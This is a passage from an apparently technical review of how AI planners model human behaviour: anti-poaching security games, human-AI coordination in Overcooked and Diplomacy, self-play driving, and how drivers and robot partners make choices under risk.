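| SU-BRQR | 58%, 12% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Maximin | 70%, 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Compared with MATCH or SU-BRQR, planning for perfect rationality leaves the defender about 0.3 better off if attackers are perfectly rational and 0.8 worse off if they follow the weighted model. MATCH and SU-BRQR choose almost the same coverage, although MATCH has no model of how often people make mistakes.

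Online workers may be poor stand-ins for terrorists, so Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts were somewhat more rational, with a coefficient of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the online workers. SU-BRQR, using weights from the online workers, still beat planning for perfect rationality in all 22 games, 19 of them significantly. Its lead over MATCH, a robust method, was smaller than it had been against the online workers, with six significant wins and three losses.

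The same thing happened when the game grew to 24 targets and nine guards. With the old weights, SU-BRQR had eight significant wins over MATCH and three losses. With weights refitted to 388 choices in the larger game, it had 11 wins and one loss.

### When the attackers come back

In all these experiments, the defender planned only once. But rangers face the same poachers month after month, and each season's patrols give them new data. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) tested whether planners would improve as they learned. Participants played poachers choosing one of 25 squares on a map of a park, where nine rangers each guarded one square. The map showed participants the chance of a ranger being in each square and the possible reward and penalty. Each group played five rounds over a couple of weeks, and an average of 38 people per group finished all five.

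With no data yet, every planner used maximin in the first round. From the second round on, one group continued to face maximin, while the others faced plans based on models that the researchers had fitted to the group's earlier choices. On a map with most of the animals near the edges of the park, the second round gave these results:

| Planning method | Defender's average result |
|---|---|
| Weighted model with noise | −5.26 |
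| Maximin | −0.18 |
| SHARP, the researchers' new model | −0.10 |

The weighted model was the one behind SU-BRQR, with some extra features. Every fitted model except SHARP did significantly worse than maximin in the second round, including one that planned for the worst of several fitted attackers. On a map with the animals near the centre, the weighted model beat maximin from the third round on, but it needed all five rounds to make up for its early losses. The other existing models never made up theirs. A version that gave different attackers different weights did worst. It was also the original basis of PAWS, a system for planning patrols against poachers.

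Kar and colleagues concluded that the models had the wrong kind of data, and that more of it wouldn't have helped. In the first round, participants had seen only one patrol plan, made with Maximin, which tends to put more rangers where there are more animals. They therefore had little chance to show how they would respond to a square with many animals and few rangers, or the reverse. Fitting the original weighted model to their choices gave coverage a positive weight, as if rangers attracted poachers, although participants had avoided the most heavily guarded squares. The researchers proved that a planner who assumed a positive weight would guard the same squares every time, leaving poachers free to poach in the others.

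When the model allowed for people misjudging probabilities, the weight became negative again. The weighted model in the table included this correction but still failed, because it had to predict how people would respond to levels of coverage they had never faced. The forecasts improved as the patrol plans changed and participants saw a wider range of coverage.

The models also did not account for whether an attacker's earlier attacks had succeeded. On average, 75% of participants who succeeded in one round attacked a similar square in the next, compared with 52% of those who had failed. Both groups had the same information when they made their choices, so a model based only on those choices, and not on their outcomes, will miss the difference.

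### How SHARP repaired the forecasts

SHARP starts with the weighted model and adjusts each square's score according to past results. Each kind of square has an attractiveness, which ranges from −1 if every attack on it failed to 1 if every attack succeeded. The model averages this figure over the rounds so far. For a kind of square that participants haven't seen, it uses the attractiveness of the five most similar kinds they have seen.

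A high figure makes the animals in a square count for more and the rangers and the walk count for less. In one example, every past attack on squares with a few animals and 25% coverage succeeded. The weighted model scores such a square at −0.29, and SHARP raises the score to 0.855. Under the noisy-rational formula, this increase makes the square about three times as likely to be attacked, relative to a square whose score hasn't changed.

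Because early data cover so few situations, SHARP makes only a quarter of the full adjustment after the first of five rounds, then a third, a half and finally all of it. A version that made the full adjustment from the start did significantly worse than SHARP, though still better than the weighted model. SHARP did significantly better than all the other methods across the rounds and on all four maps.

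Contrary to prospect theory, participants gave too little weight to small probabilities and too much to large ones. On one of the fitted curves, a 25% chance of meeting a ranger has a weight of about 17% and a 75% chance has a weight of about 87%, while prospect theory's usual formula for losses gives 29% and 63%. Participants seem to have treated lightly guarded squares as nearly safe and heavily guarded ones as nearly hopeless.

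The weighted model adds up features instead of multiplying payoffs by probabilities, so its curve may mean something different from prospect theory's. But *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), a longer version of the study, tried multiplying and got a curve of the same shape, though the predictions were less accurate. Some earlier studies of gambles had also found such curves. The direction of a bias can evidently change from one setting to another. Getting it wrong matters here, because a planner who trusted prospect theory would expect a small chance of meeting a ranger to deter more poachers than it did in these experiments.

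Some of the participants' habits may have been sensible. Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, had people play a poacher for 100 rounds against a computerised ranger. Most visited sites roughly in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino there, which is far from equilibrium play. If one site had a rhino 80% of the time and another 40%, these people would go to the better site about twice as often. In equilibrium, a poacher who uses both sites goes to the better one slightly less often than the other, because the ranger guards it more.

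Liu and Halpern then simulated poachers with limited memory, who behaved in much the same way. Giving extra weight to being caught often improved their results, because a ranger who has just caught someone at a site is likely to return. A ranger who treated this habit of the poachers as random error would keep returning to sites they had left.

### Patrols in real parks

The longer study of SHARP included an experiment with wildlife security experts at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia, and SHARP again did best. The experts knew far more about poaching than online workers do, but the experiment still tested SHARP against volunteers rather than poachers.

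The software for real patrols has largely moved away from explicit models of how poachers choose. According to *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025), PAWS began in 2014 with the noisy weighted model. By 2020, researchers were combining many simple statistical forecasts of where poaching would occur, and rangers could use them through SMART, a software platform for conservation work. The 2025 paper trains a generative neural network, of the kind that produces images, to forecast the risk in each part of a park from past patrols and environmental data. Such a forecast needs no assumption about whether poachers are rational, but it may fail when patrols change and poachers respond.

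*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports that one patrol-planning tool was piloted in Africa and then put into regular use. The tool uses terrain, animal activity and data on human behaviour, and sends rangers to some less familiar areas as well as to known hotspots. Those visits are valuable because rangers find snares only where they look, so a rarely visited area can seem safe in the records when nobody has checked it. The second-round forecasts in Kar and colleagues' game failed for the same reason. The 2020 forecasts dealt with this problem partly by grouping the data by how heavily rangers had patrolled each area.

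Regular use doesn't show which assumption about poachers works best, and snare counts can't easily show it either. Rangers may find more snares because forecasts have improved or poaching has increased, and fewer because patrols have deterred poachers or searched the wrong places. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning similar areas to different planning methods and then searching all of them equally thoroughly. The guarantee that Li and Huang offered in 2026 can't replace such a trial, because their method requires a game with known payoffs and strictly opposed interests, conditions that a real park doesn't meet.

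## A shared kitchen: partners trained with copies of themselves or with models of people

Equilibrium play is safe against an opponent whose gain is always the player's loss, but not when two agents share a goal, because a mistake by either hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which an artificial agent makes a move that should earn the pair 8 points, but its human partner slips and they get 1, the worst possible result.

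Cooperation can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two cooks carry onions around a ring-shaped corridor that is too narrow for them to pass each other. If they go the same way round, they serve ten soups. If they go opposite ways, they block each other and serve none. Both going clockwise and both going anticlockwise are Nash equilibria, so a cook can't use a rational-choice model to predict which way the other will go. If one always goes clockwise because they expect their partner to, and the other always goes anticlockwise for the same reason, they will serve no soup even though each is acting sensibly.

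A cook who picks a direction at random is guaranteed an average of five soups with any partner, but the average stays at five even when the partner would have gone the right way. It would be better to see which way the partner goes and follow. This takes only a moment if the partner sets off promptly, but if both cooks wait to follow, neither will move.

An agent trained by self-play doesn't face this problem during training, because its partner is a copy with the same habits. So it learns to rely on a partner who is very skilled and always goes the same way round the kitchen. Some of these habits are hard for anyone else to understand. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together. These agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately guess.

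### Cooking with real people

To measure what this costs, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily bump into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for different jobs.
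- Coordination Ring is a loop like the corridor above.
- In Forced Coordination, neither player can make and serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round.

The researchers trained one agent by self-play, another in a small population of agents that learned together, and a third with an imitation of human players as its partner. To make the imitation, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a neural network on half of them to predict a player's next move. The imitation copies whatever people do, including their slowness and wasted steps, but contains no theory of human error. A second network, trained on the other half of the games, stood in for a human in the first tests.

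The self-play agent scored very well with its copy and far worse with the simulated human. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, for example, self-play agents used only the top pot, while people use both. The agent waited for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The agent trained with an imitation of human play learned to use both pots and did much better overall.

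Carroll and colleagues also tested programs that plan ahead instead of learning by practice. A planner that assumed its partner would carry out the best joint plan did badly with the simulated human, partly because people move more slowly than that plan requires. Giving the planner an exact model of the simulated human solved the problem, but a nearly correct model could still lead to a very bad plan. When the planner used the other imitation, which came from similar people in the same kitchens, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The planner always chose its best move and the simulated human always chose its most likely one, so neither did anything to break the loop.

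In the test with real people, 60 Mechanical Turk workers each played in all five kitchens with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but this excluded 41 games, mostly because the person wasn't trying to cook and was, for example, blocking the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = 0.06). The result with all the games matters too, because an agent in everyday use would also meet people who test its limits.

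The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people adapted. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned to move, but the simulated human couldn't learn. Tests with a partner who never adapts may exaggerate how much a bad forecast hurts performance, since a real partner will often compensate for it.

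### Can varied partners replace a model of people?

The imitation behaves more randomly than a self-play agent does, so practising with it may have prepared the agent for more situations, whether or not the imitation resembled a human. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation for their result and thought it unlikely, but *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent could learn to cook with people by practising only with other agents, provided they were varied enough.

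Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so some may learn to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. The researchers keep three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then trains with all 96. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The table shows the average number of soups that agents trained in different ways delivered with a simulated human, and with an untrained partner that moved at random:

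| Practice partners | With the simulated human | With a random partner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, half-trained and untrained | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |

The agent needed to practise with partners who were bad at cooking, not only with 32 experts who had different habits. Variety in skill therefore provided much of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues had got from imitation. An untrained agent is a crude model of human error, but practising with one teaches an agent not to depend on its partner doing the right thing.

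Strouse and colleagues also tested the approach with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with an imitation of people. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though their preference for it over the imitation-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). The imitation-trained agent did better than the agent trained by plain self-play, as Carroll and colleagues had found.

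This result doesn't show that training with varied partners beats training with a good model of people. The imitations were trained on only 12,000 time steps of play in each kitchen, compared with 18,000 in the earlier study, and better ones might have produced a better partner. The researchers didn't need human data to train their agent, but they chose the number of practice partners by testing with the simulated human trained on recordings of people.

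Practising with partners of varied skill also can't prepare an agent for a person who wants something different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen that accepts orders for both onion and tomato soup, and a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the pot anyway, which produced worthless mixed soup. All its practice partners had learned to earn the same reward, some better than others, so it had never trained with one that had a preference of its own.

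People's habits in the kitchen also vary. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring and found that the people followed several conventions. Only the agent that had practised with deliberately different conventions scored higher on average than people did with an expert human partner. A model that imitates people's average habits could miss this variety.

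*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) gives further support for practising with imperfect partners. In its tests, 40 people played one-minute games with agents, and the agent that had practised with varied, suboptimal partners coordinated well with people too. Scores with people were generally lower than scores with other agents. The researchers attributed this to differences in people's experience of the game.

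*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners during training. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits, closer to those of people. *CooT* (2025) trains agents to adjust to a new partner as they play, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) has the agent predict what its partner intends when each can see only part of the kitchen. An agent that can do this well doesn't need an accurate model of people in general or a correct guess about their habits, but it has to learn quickly because a game lasts only a minute or so.

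### Diplomacy: staying close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, players have to cooperate and compete at once. Seven players each run a country and try to control a majority of the 34 supply centres, all moving at the same time. A player who attacks everyone usually gets nowhere, so players need to work out who will support whom. In the version that most researchers study, they can't talk and must show their intentions through their moves.

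The number of players affected how well self-play worked for DORA, a Diplomacy agent that Anton Bakhtin and colleagues had trained without any human data. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA was better than any human in a two-player version where one side's gain was the other's loss, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone but copies of itself. The training method was the same, but equilibrium play is only sure to be safe in the two-player game.

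Researchers improved on this by combining search, in which the program looks for strong moves, with a penalty for departing from human play. They first train a network to imitate human games, then subtract a penalty that grows as the program's move probabilities get further from the imitation's. For a single decision, the best compromise is:

P(a) is proportional to h(a) × exp(V(a) / λ)

Here h(a) is the probability that a person would make move a, V(a) is the value of the move, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose 90% of people make one move and 10% make another worth one unit more. The program makes the better move 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 86% of the time with λ = 0.25. A very large λ gives pure imitation, and a λ close to zero gives the best move almost every time.

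If people made every move equally often, this would be the noisy-rational formula with a rationality coefficient of 1/λ. But because it starts from how often people actually make each move, it can predict that most of them will make the worse move, which a noisy-rational model can't. Search with this penalty predicted human moves at least as accurately as pure imitation did, and played much better. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that agents trained this way also coordinated better with human partners.

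### Learning to drive without watching people

The strongest evidence that agents can do without human data comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program at Apple without any recordings of human drivers. The program drove 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow, in traffic made up entirely of copies of itself, with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians at a time.

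The program earned rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, harsh manoeuvres and running red lights or stop signs. The researchers varied the size of these rewards and penalties at random from one road user to the next, so the copies drove differently. Some were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No car could see another's settings, so each had to be prepared for every kind of driver. The program therefore practised with a wide range of partners, as in Fictitious Co-Play.

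It also learned much about people indirectly, because the researchers had built human rules into the rewards. Two agents meeting in a corridor have no reason to prefer one side, but cars penalised for leaving the correct lane learn which side to use. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their rewards minimal, but Cornelisse and colleagues point out that the nine terms each had to be tuned by hand, and consider this a laborious substitute for human data.

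The program beat the best specialised systems on three standard tests without any practice on them. In one test, nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers judged that nine were unavoidable because of errors in the data or the starting positions, four involved simulated pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two happened because other road users broke traffic-light rules. In another test, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers considered only five both avoidable and the program's fault.

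No person drove the other cars in the Waymax and nuPlan tests, although the paper describes these scenes as recorded traffic with human drivers. The cars used versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. They followed routes that real drivers had taken in Waymax and the middle of the lane in nuPlan. In the third test, CARLA, the other cars followed hand-written rules. The program could therefore handle drivers unlike itself, but the tests don't show how it would deal with a person who hesitates, waves it through or misjudges a gap.

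A much longer simulation produced the paper's most impressive figure, an average of over 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. But every other road user in that simulation was a copy of the program, with settings that put safety first, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the program would drive among people.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

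Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, compared how well a program drove among copies of itself and among human drivers in the same scenes. The scenes were nine-second recordings of real traffic from Waymo, the robotaxi company. The program controlled every car in one test. In the other, it controlled a single car chosen at random while the rest repeated exactly what human drivers had done.

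One program learned by plain self-play, with a reward only for reaching its destination. Another also received a small penalty for driving differently from an imitation of people, which the researchers had trained on just 30 minutes of human driving. The table shows the results in 10,000 scenes that neither program had seen before:

| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed humans | Goal reached with replayed humans |
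|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67% |
| Self-play with human data | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76% |
| Imitation alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44% |

With plain self-play, the collision rate tripled when human drivers replaced the copies. The small penalty removed over half of that increase. The imitation alone collided about as often with copies as with human drivers, but reached its goal in less than half of the scenes. So human data was most useful for choosing between ways of driving that self-play could already carry out well.

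The average also includes many drivers who had little need to coordinate, since more than 70% of the recorded drivers never crossed another vehicle's path. In the training scenes, the plain self-play program collided 40% to 65% of the time among drivers who crossed at least one path. This may be part of why self-play looks better in driving than in a cramped kitchen, where the two players are in each other's way for the whole game.

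Scale makes a large difference too. In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 billion steps of practice, up from 140 million. The program trained by self-play alone now collided with replayed human drivers in only 2.7% of scenes, although changes to the simulator, the rewards and the choice of car probably account for some of the improvement. Collisions that were the program's fault fell from 2.1% of scenes without human data to 0.7% with 30 minutes of it. More data made little difference, with a rate of 0.8% at 30 hours. With only 10 minutes, at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but total collisions rose to 3.9%.

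Human data also made the at-fault collisions less severe. The change in speed at impact exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of them without human data and in 2.0% with it. The program took longer to finish a scene with human data, an average of 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Cornelisse and colleagues explain this with Simon's idea that people settle for choices that are good enough. People want to arrive on time, while a program rewarded for arriving sooner will squeeze through any gap it can, which other drivers don't expect even if the gap is wide enough.

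*TerraZero* (2026), which also trains without demonstrations, reasonably objects that keeping a program close to human driving ties it to the situations and habits in the recordings, when self-play might discover something better. A program that copies people too closely could also copy their bad habits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that repeating the recorded drivers' actions in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, largely because the data was noisy, but their program learned to ignore many of these errors. Unlike *TerraZero*, *SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play close to a large model of human driving, which had learned from 500,000 recorded scenes, according to Cornelisse and colleagues.

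*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to train cars in a similar way to Gigaflow's using freely available software, with the aim of eventually using them in the Estonian city of Tartu. The cars didn't perform as well as Gigaflow's. That could be due to the changes the researchers made or to the software, so the result is weak evidence about whether self-play needs human data.

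As in Bouzidi and colleagues' planner tests, the replayed drivers couldn't react by braking or swerving, so some of the collisions in the table might not have happened with real drivers. But a real driver surprised by the car might also swerve into somebody else, which a recording can't show. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest letting people drive alongside the programs in virtual reality, where a wrong forecast wouldn't injure anyone.

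## A driver at a yellow light: predicting choices under risk in traffic

The programs that learned to drive by self-play did not explicitly model why a human driver stops or goes. Some researchers do model this, so that a car can forecast what a driver will do. The yellow-light example comes from Kwon and colleagues, who compared a noisy-rational model with a noisy version of prospect theory.

The researchers asked 30 online workers to imagine returning a rental car and coming up to a yellow light. Stopping would make them late and cost them a fee, while running a red light would mean a $500 ticket. A driver who accelerated had a 5% chance of meeting a red light in some versions of the question and a 95% chance in others. The researchers also varied what they told participants about this chance, giving no probability, the exact figure, or a track record such as 19 red lights for the last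 380 cars that accelerated. Participants had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

Most people stopped in every version. Stopping was the better choice when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, but according to the researchers it was the worse one when the chance was 5%. Drivers in the 5% version were too cautious, unlike the driver in the paper's introduction, who speeds up when braking would be better. A noisy-rational model can't rank the worse option first, so only the fitted prospect-theory model could explain why most of them stopped. It overstated both the chance of a red light and the loss from running it.

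Kwon and colleagues scored the models by the logarithm of a divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares of choices are from the real ones. Prospect theory averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3, where lower is better. For a forecast of 50%, these scores correspond to errors of about 4 and 14 percentage points. Prospect theory's advantage came from the 5% versions, and the two models did equally well at 95%.

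Prospect theory was very unlikely to lose this comparison. The researchers scored both models on the same choices they had fitted them to, and in each version the models had to match only the share of people who stopped. Prospect theory has enough adjustable parameters to match almost any share. In a follow-up, it also fitted simulated drivers who, instead of stopping, accelerated into a 95% chance of a red light. Because it can fit either habit afterwards, its good fit doesn't show that it could help a waiting car predict which one to expect.

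The waiting car should stay put under both models, so the better fit wouldn't have changed its decision either. If just one of the 30 participants accelerated, the share is 3%, far above the 0.5% limit in the earlier example.

### Caution or bias?

Whether the cautious drivers made a mistake depends on the late fee, and Kwon and colleagues don't say how large it was. A 5% chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average. If the fee was $30, drivers who stopped paid $5 more than that to avoid any risk of losing $500. People who buy insurance make the same trade, and a rational-choice model allows for it, because each extra dollar lost can hurt more than the one before. Prospect theory with its standard 1992 parameters predicts stopping for any fee up to about $41. For a fee between $25 and $41, either risk aversion or bias could explain the result. Participants may also have wanted to obey the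 law or avoid a crash, and neither model includes those motives.

When one option had a much higher expected value than the other, participants chose it in 93% of trials. They were cautious only when caution meant giving up little expected value.

A second experiment used the forecasts in a task where a person and a robot arm built a tower out of five cups. The person could aim for either of two designs. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time and then earned nothing. In preliminary studies, according to Stanford AI Lab's *modeling risky humans*, people preferred the stable tower 84% of the time.

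Ten people then worked with the real robot, and they built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisy-rational model, it predicted the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup its partner wanted and had to replan. People finished significantly sooner when the robot predicted the stable tower. The arm also travelled a shorter distance, but that difference was borderline (t = 2.24, while a two-sided test with ten people requires 2.26).

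A correct forecast helped, but it didn't have to come from prospect theory. The table compares three ways of valuing the towers. The second and third use prospect theory's 1992 value curve (exponent 0.88), and the third also uses the 1992 probability weights.

| How the person values a tower | Stable | Unstable | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points and true probabilities | 20.0 | 21.0 | Unstable |
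| Curved value and true probabilities | 14.0 | 12.0 | Stable |
| Curved value and weighted probabilities | 14.0 | 15.7 | Unstable |

The curve alone correctly predicts the stable tower, and it describes ordinary risk aversion. A slight curve is enough, since any exponent below 0.97 favours that tower. Probability weighting, which makes prospect theory a theory of error here, treats the 20% chance as 26% and makes the prediction wrong again. The robot's model was right because the researchers had fitted its parameters to people's choices. Lowering the exponent from 0.88 to 0.80, for example, would have been enough to correct the prediction. A noisy-rational model with slightly curved utilities would also have predicted the stable tower, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test one.

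Such caution is hard to call rational if utility depends on a person's total wealth. A small gamble barely changes that wealth, so a rational person should care almost entirely about the average payoff. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that wealth-based risk aversion strong enough to explain caution about small sums would imply absurd caution about large ones. The curve in the table avoids this problem only by starting from zero points and ignoring the person's wealth outside the game, which is close to using a reference point, as prospect theory does. The choice of tower may therefore support one part of prospect theory, but it gives no reason to think that people misjudged the odds.

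Participants also had too little evidence to tell whether the unstable tower stood 20% of the time or 19%, and it is the better bet only if it stands more than 19% of the time. Online participants had watched five videos of it, in which it stood once, and those in the laboratory had ten practice trials with the robot.

A maze experiment in the paper's appendix provides better evidence of bias. Seventeen people each played two games, in which they had a 95% chance of being in one version of a maze and a 5% chance of being in another with different rewards. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the other, where prospect theory predicted significantly better. Twelve players gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. But 15 players also took a safe reward of about 0.9 over 1.6 with a 5% risk of losing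 10, even though the gamble was worth slightly more on average.

At least ten people must have made both choices. Someone who is simply risk-averse would never take the first gamble, but someone who exaggerates a 5% chance would find the long shot more attractive and the rare loss more frightening. The 1992 parameters predict both choices without any fitting. But the players had only two minutes per game, so some may have used rules of thumb instead of weighing the odds.

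### What happens when the bias model is wrong

If the same people seek some risks and avoid others, a robot needs to infer whether its partner is seeking or avoiding risk. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built an agent that infers its partner's attitude to risk during the task and adapts to it. In simulations with risk-sensitive partners, it coordinated better than an agent that assumed its partner was rational. The simulated partners had the kind of bias the agent was designed to detect, so the result shows that the method works if people have that bias.

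In a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Smith and Zhang also measured the effect of assuming the wrong bias. They trained one robot policy to work with risk-averse partners and another to work with risk-seeking ones, then had 38 people play seven pursuit games each, some with the policy that matched their attitude to risk and others with the wrong one. With the wrong policy, teams earned less, completed fewer tasks and took longer to finish games, and people trusted the robot less. These mismatched teams also took more risks when the person was risk-averse and fewer when the person was risk-seeking.

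To make people cautious or bold, the experimenters told some that a large penalty was likely and others that a small penalty was unlikely. A rational person would also be more careful after hearing the first message. The mismatched robots therefore had the wrong model of their partners' beliefs, and a robot with a rational-choice model could fail in the same way. The experiment didn't include a robot that modelled its partners as rational, so it can't show whether a wrong bias model is worse than no bias model.

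### Inferring a driver's goals or copying the driver's behaviour

A car could predict how drivers will move without any theory of what they want, using a neural network trained on recordings of drivers. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), compared the two approaches using simulated drivers.

In the test, an automated car is in the middle of three lanes, and lorries ahead of it block the middle and right lanes. A human driver is approaching from behind. The automated car does best by moving into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. It can also let the human pass first, but this takes longer.

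One planner modelled the driver as pursuing a weighted sum of five goals: keeping clear of other cars, staying in lane, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly. It had to learn only the weights. It also assumed, unrealistically, that the driver knew what the automated car was about to do. In the first experiment, the simulated driver matched these assumptions exactly.

This planner could merge in front of the human from the start, when it had learned only from recordings of a person driving alone. It assumed that people want to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would make room. The neural network had learned from the same recordings, which didn't show drivers reacting to anyone, so its planner let the human pass.

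More data didn't fix this, even when it came from the automated car's own encounters with the human. The car never tried to merge in front, so the data contained no examples of the driver making room. Without them, the network couldn't learn to predict that response, so the car still didn't try. Forecasts of poachers failed in much the same way when participants had seen only one kind of patrol. The network caught up with the goal-based planner only after the researchers added recordings of the best possible plan being carried out, and it needed roughly ten times as much data. A third method, which learned what to do without forecasting the driver, needed far more data still and never did as well.

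Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the goal-based planner's assumptions. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, another panicked and stopped when a car came too close behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the automated car. The goal-based planner still did better when data were scarce. With enough data, the network matched the planner in most cases but did not outperform it.

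Some of this success was luck. The goal-based planner wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so it merged in front. Because it planned only a short way ahead, a correct prediction would have made it wait and score lower over the whole drive. This is another case where a worse prediction led to a better score. On a real road, the same mistake could cause a crash. Swamy and colleagues expect that networks would usually do better given enough data from the right situations. Most of their altered drivers still pursued sensible goals, but with limited sight, foresight or control, so the experiment shows little about drivers who misjudge risk.

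### How drivers make up their minds

All the models discussed so far treat a choice as instantaneous. But a driver waiting to turn watches the gap shrink while deciding, and turning a second too late can be as dangerous as choosing wrongly. Evidence-accumulation models predict both what a driver will do and when. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply these models to traffic.

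Nearly all of these use some form of this equation:

dD = v dt + σ dW

D is the evidence the driver has gathered, with positive values favouring going and negative values favouring waiting. The drift v is how strongly the situation favours going at that moment, and the last term adds random noise. The driver goes when D reaches an upper boundary a and waits when it reaches −a. A driver who is inclined to go before looking starts closer to the upper boundary.

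Suppose the drift stays constant and the driver starts undecided, with D at zero. The chance of going is then:

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²))

This is the noisy-rational formula for two options, with v as the difference in value and 2a/σ² as the rationality coefficient. A low coefficient can therefore mean that the driver decided quickly, on little evidence. The table shows what happens at different boundaries when v is 0.5 and σ is 1:

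| Boundary | Rationality coefficient | Chance of the better choice | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.24 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 3.05 seconds |

Raising accuracy from 73% to 88% more than triples the decision time. A driver with one second to spare may do best to accept more mistakes, which is bounded rationality in Simon's sense. A coefficient estimated from unhurried drivers will therefore be too high for hurried ones.

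In traffic, the drift changes as the other car approaches. In their model of left turns, Arkady Zgonnikov and colleagues made the drift depend on the oncoming car's distance and how soon it would arrive. In their first study, a model with fixed boundaries could account for drivers' choices, but accounting for how long they took to choose required boundaries that fell as the gap closed, as if drivers settled for less evidence when time was running out. In a second study, where the oncoming car sped up or slowed down, the fit improved when the model started closer to "go", but not when its boundaries fell.

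In *Are you sure?* (2024), Bontje and Zgonnikov tried separate accumulators for going and waiting, because going is riskier and may call for a different way of gathering evidence. They also asked drivers how confident they were. According to the review, only these confidence ratings could distinguish the two designs, and the ratings favoured a single accumulator that keeps running after the decision.

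One of the reviewed models, by Liu and co-workers in 2024 (not the Liu who tested language models on gambles), deals with yellow lights. The drift shifted from going to stopping as the time needed to reach the stop line increased, and drivers needed the least evidence at intermediate times. After fitting the model to some conditions, the researchers could predict drivers' behaviour in another. The model is more useful to a waiting car than a survey about a 5% chance, because the car can measure how far away the oncoming driver is.

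Gustav Markkula proposed in 2014 that drivers decide when to brake by adding up looming over time, where looming is the rate at which the car in front grows in their field of view. His model reproduced when people brake behind a slowing car but predicted braking too early behind a stationary one. In a model of merging by Olger Siebinga and colleagues, drivers keep to their current plan until the risk they perceive becomes too high, then change it. Siebinga and colleagues compared this model with pairs of people merging in a simulator.

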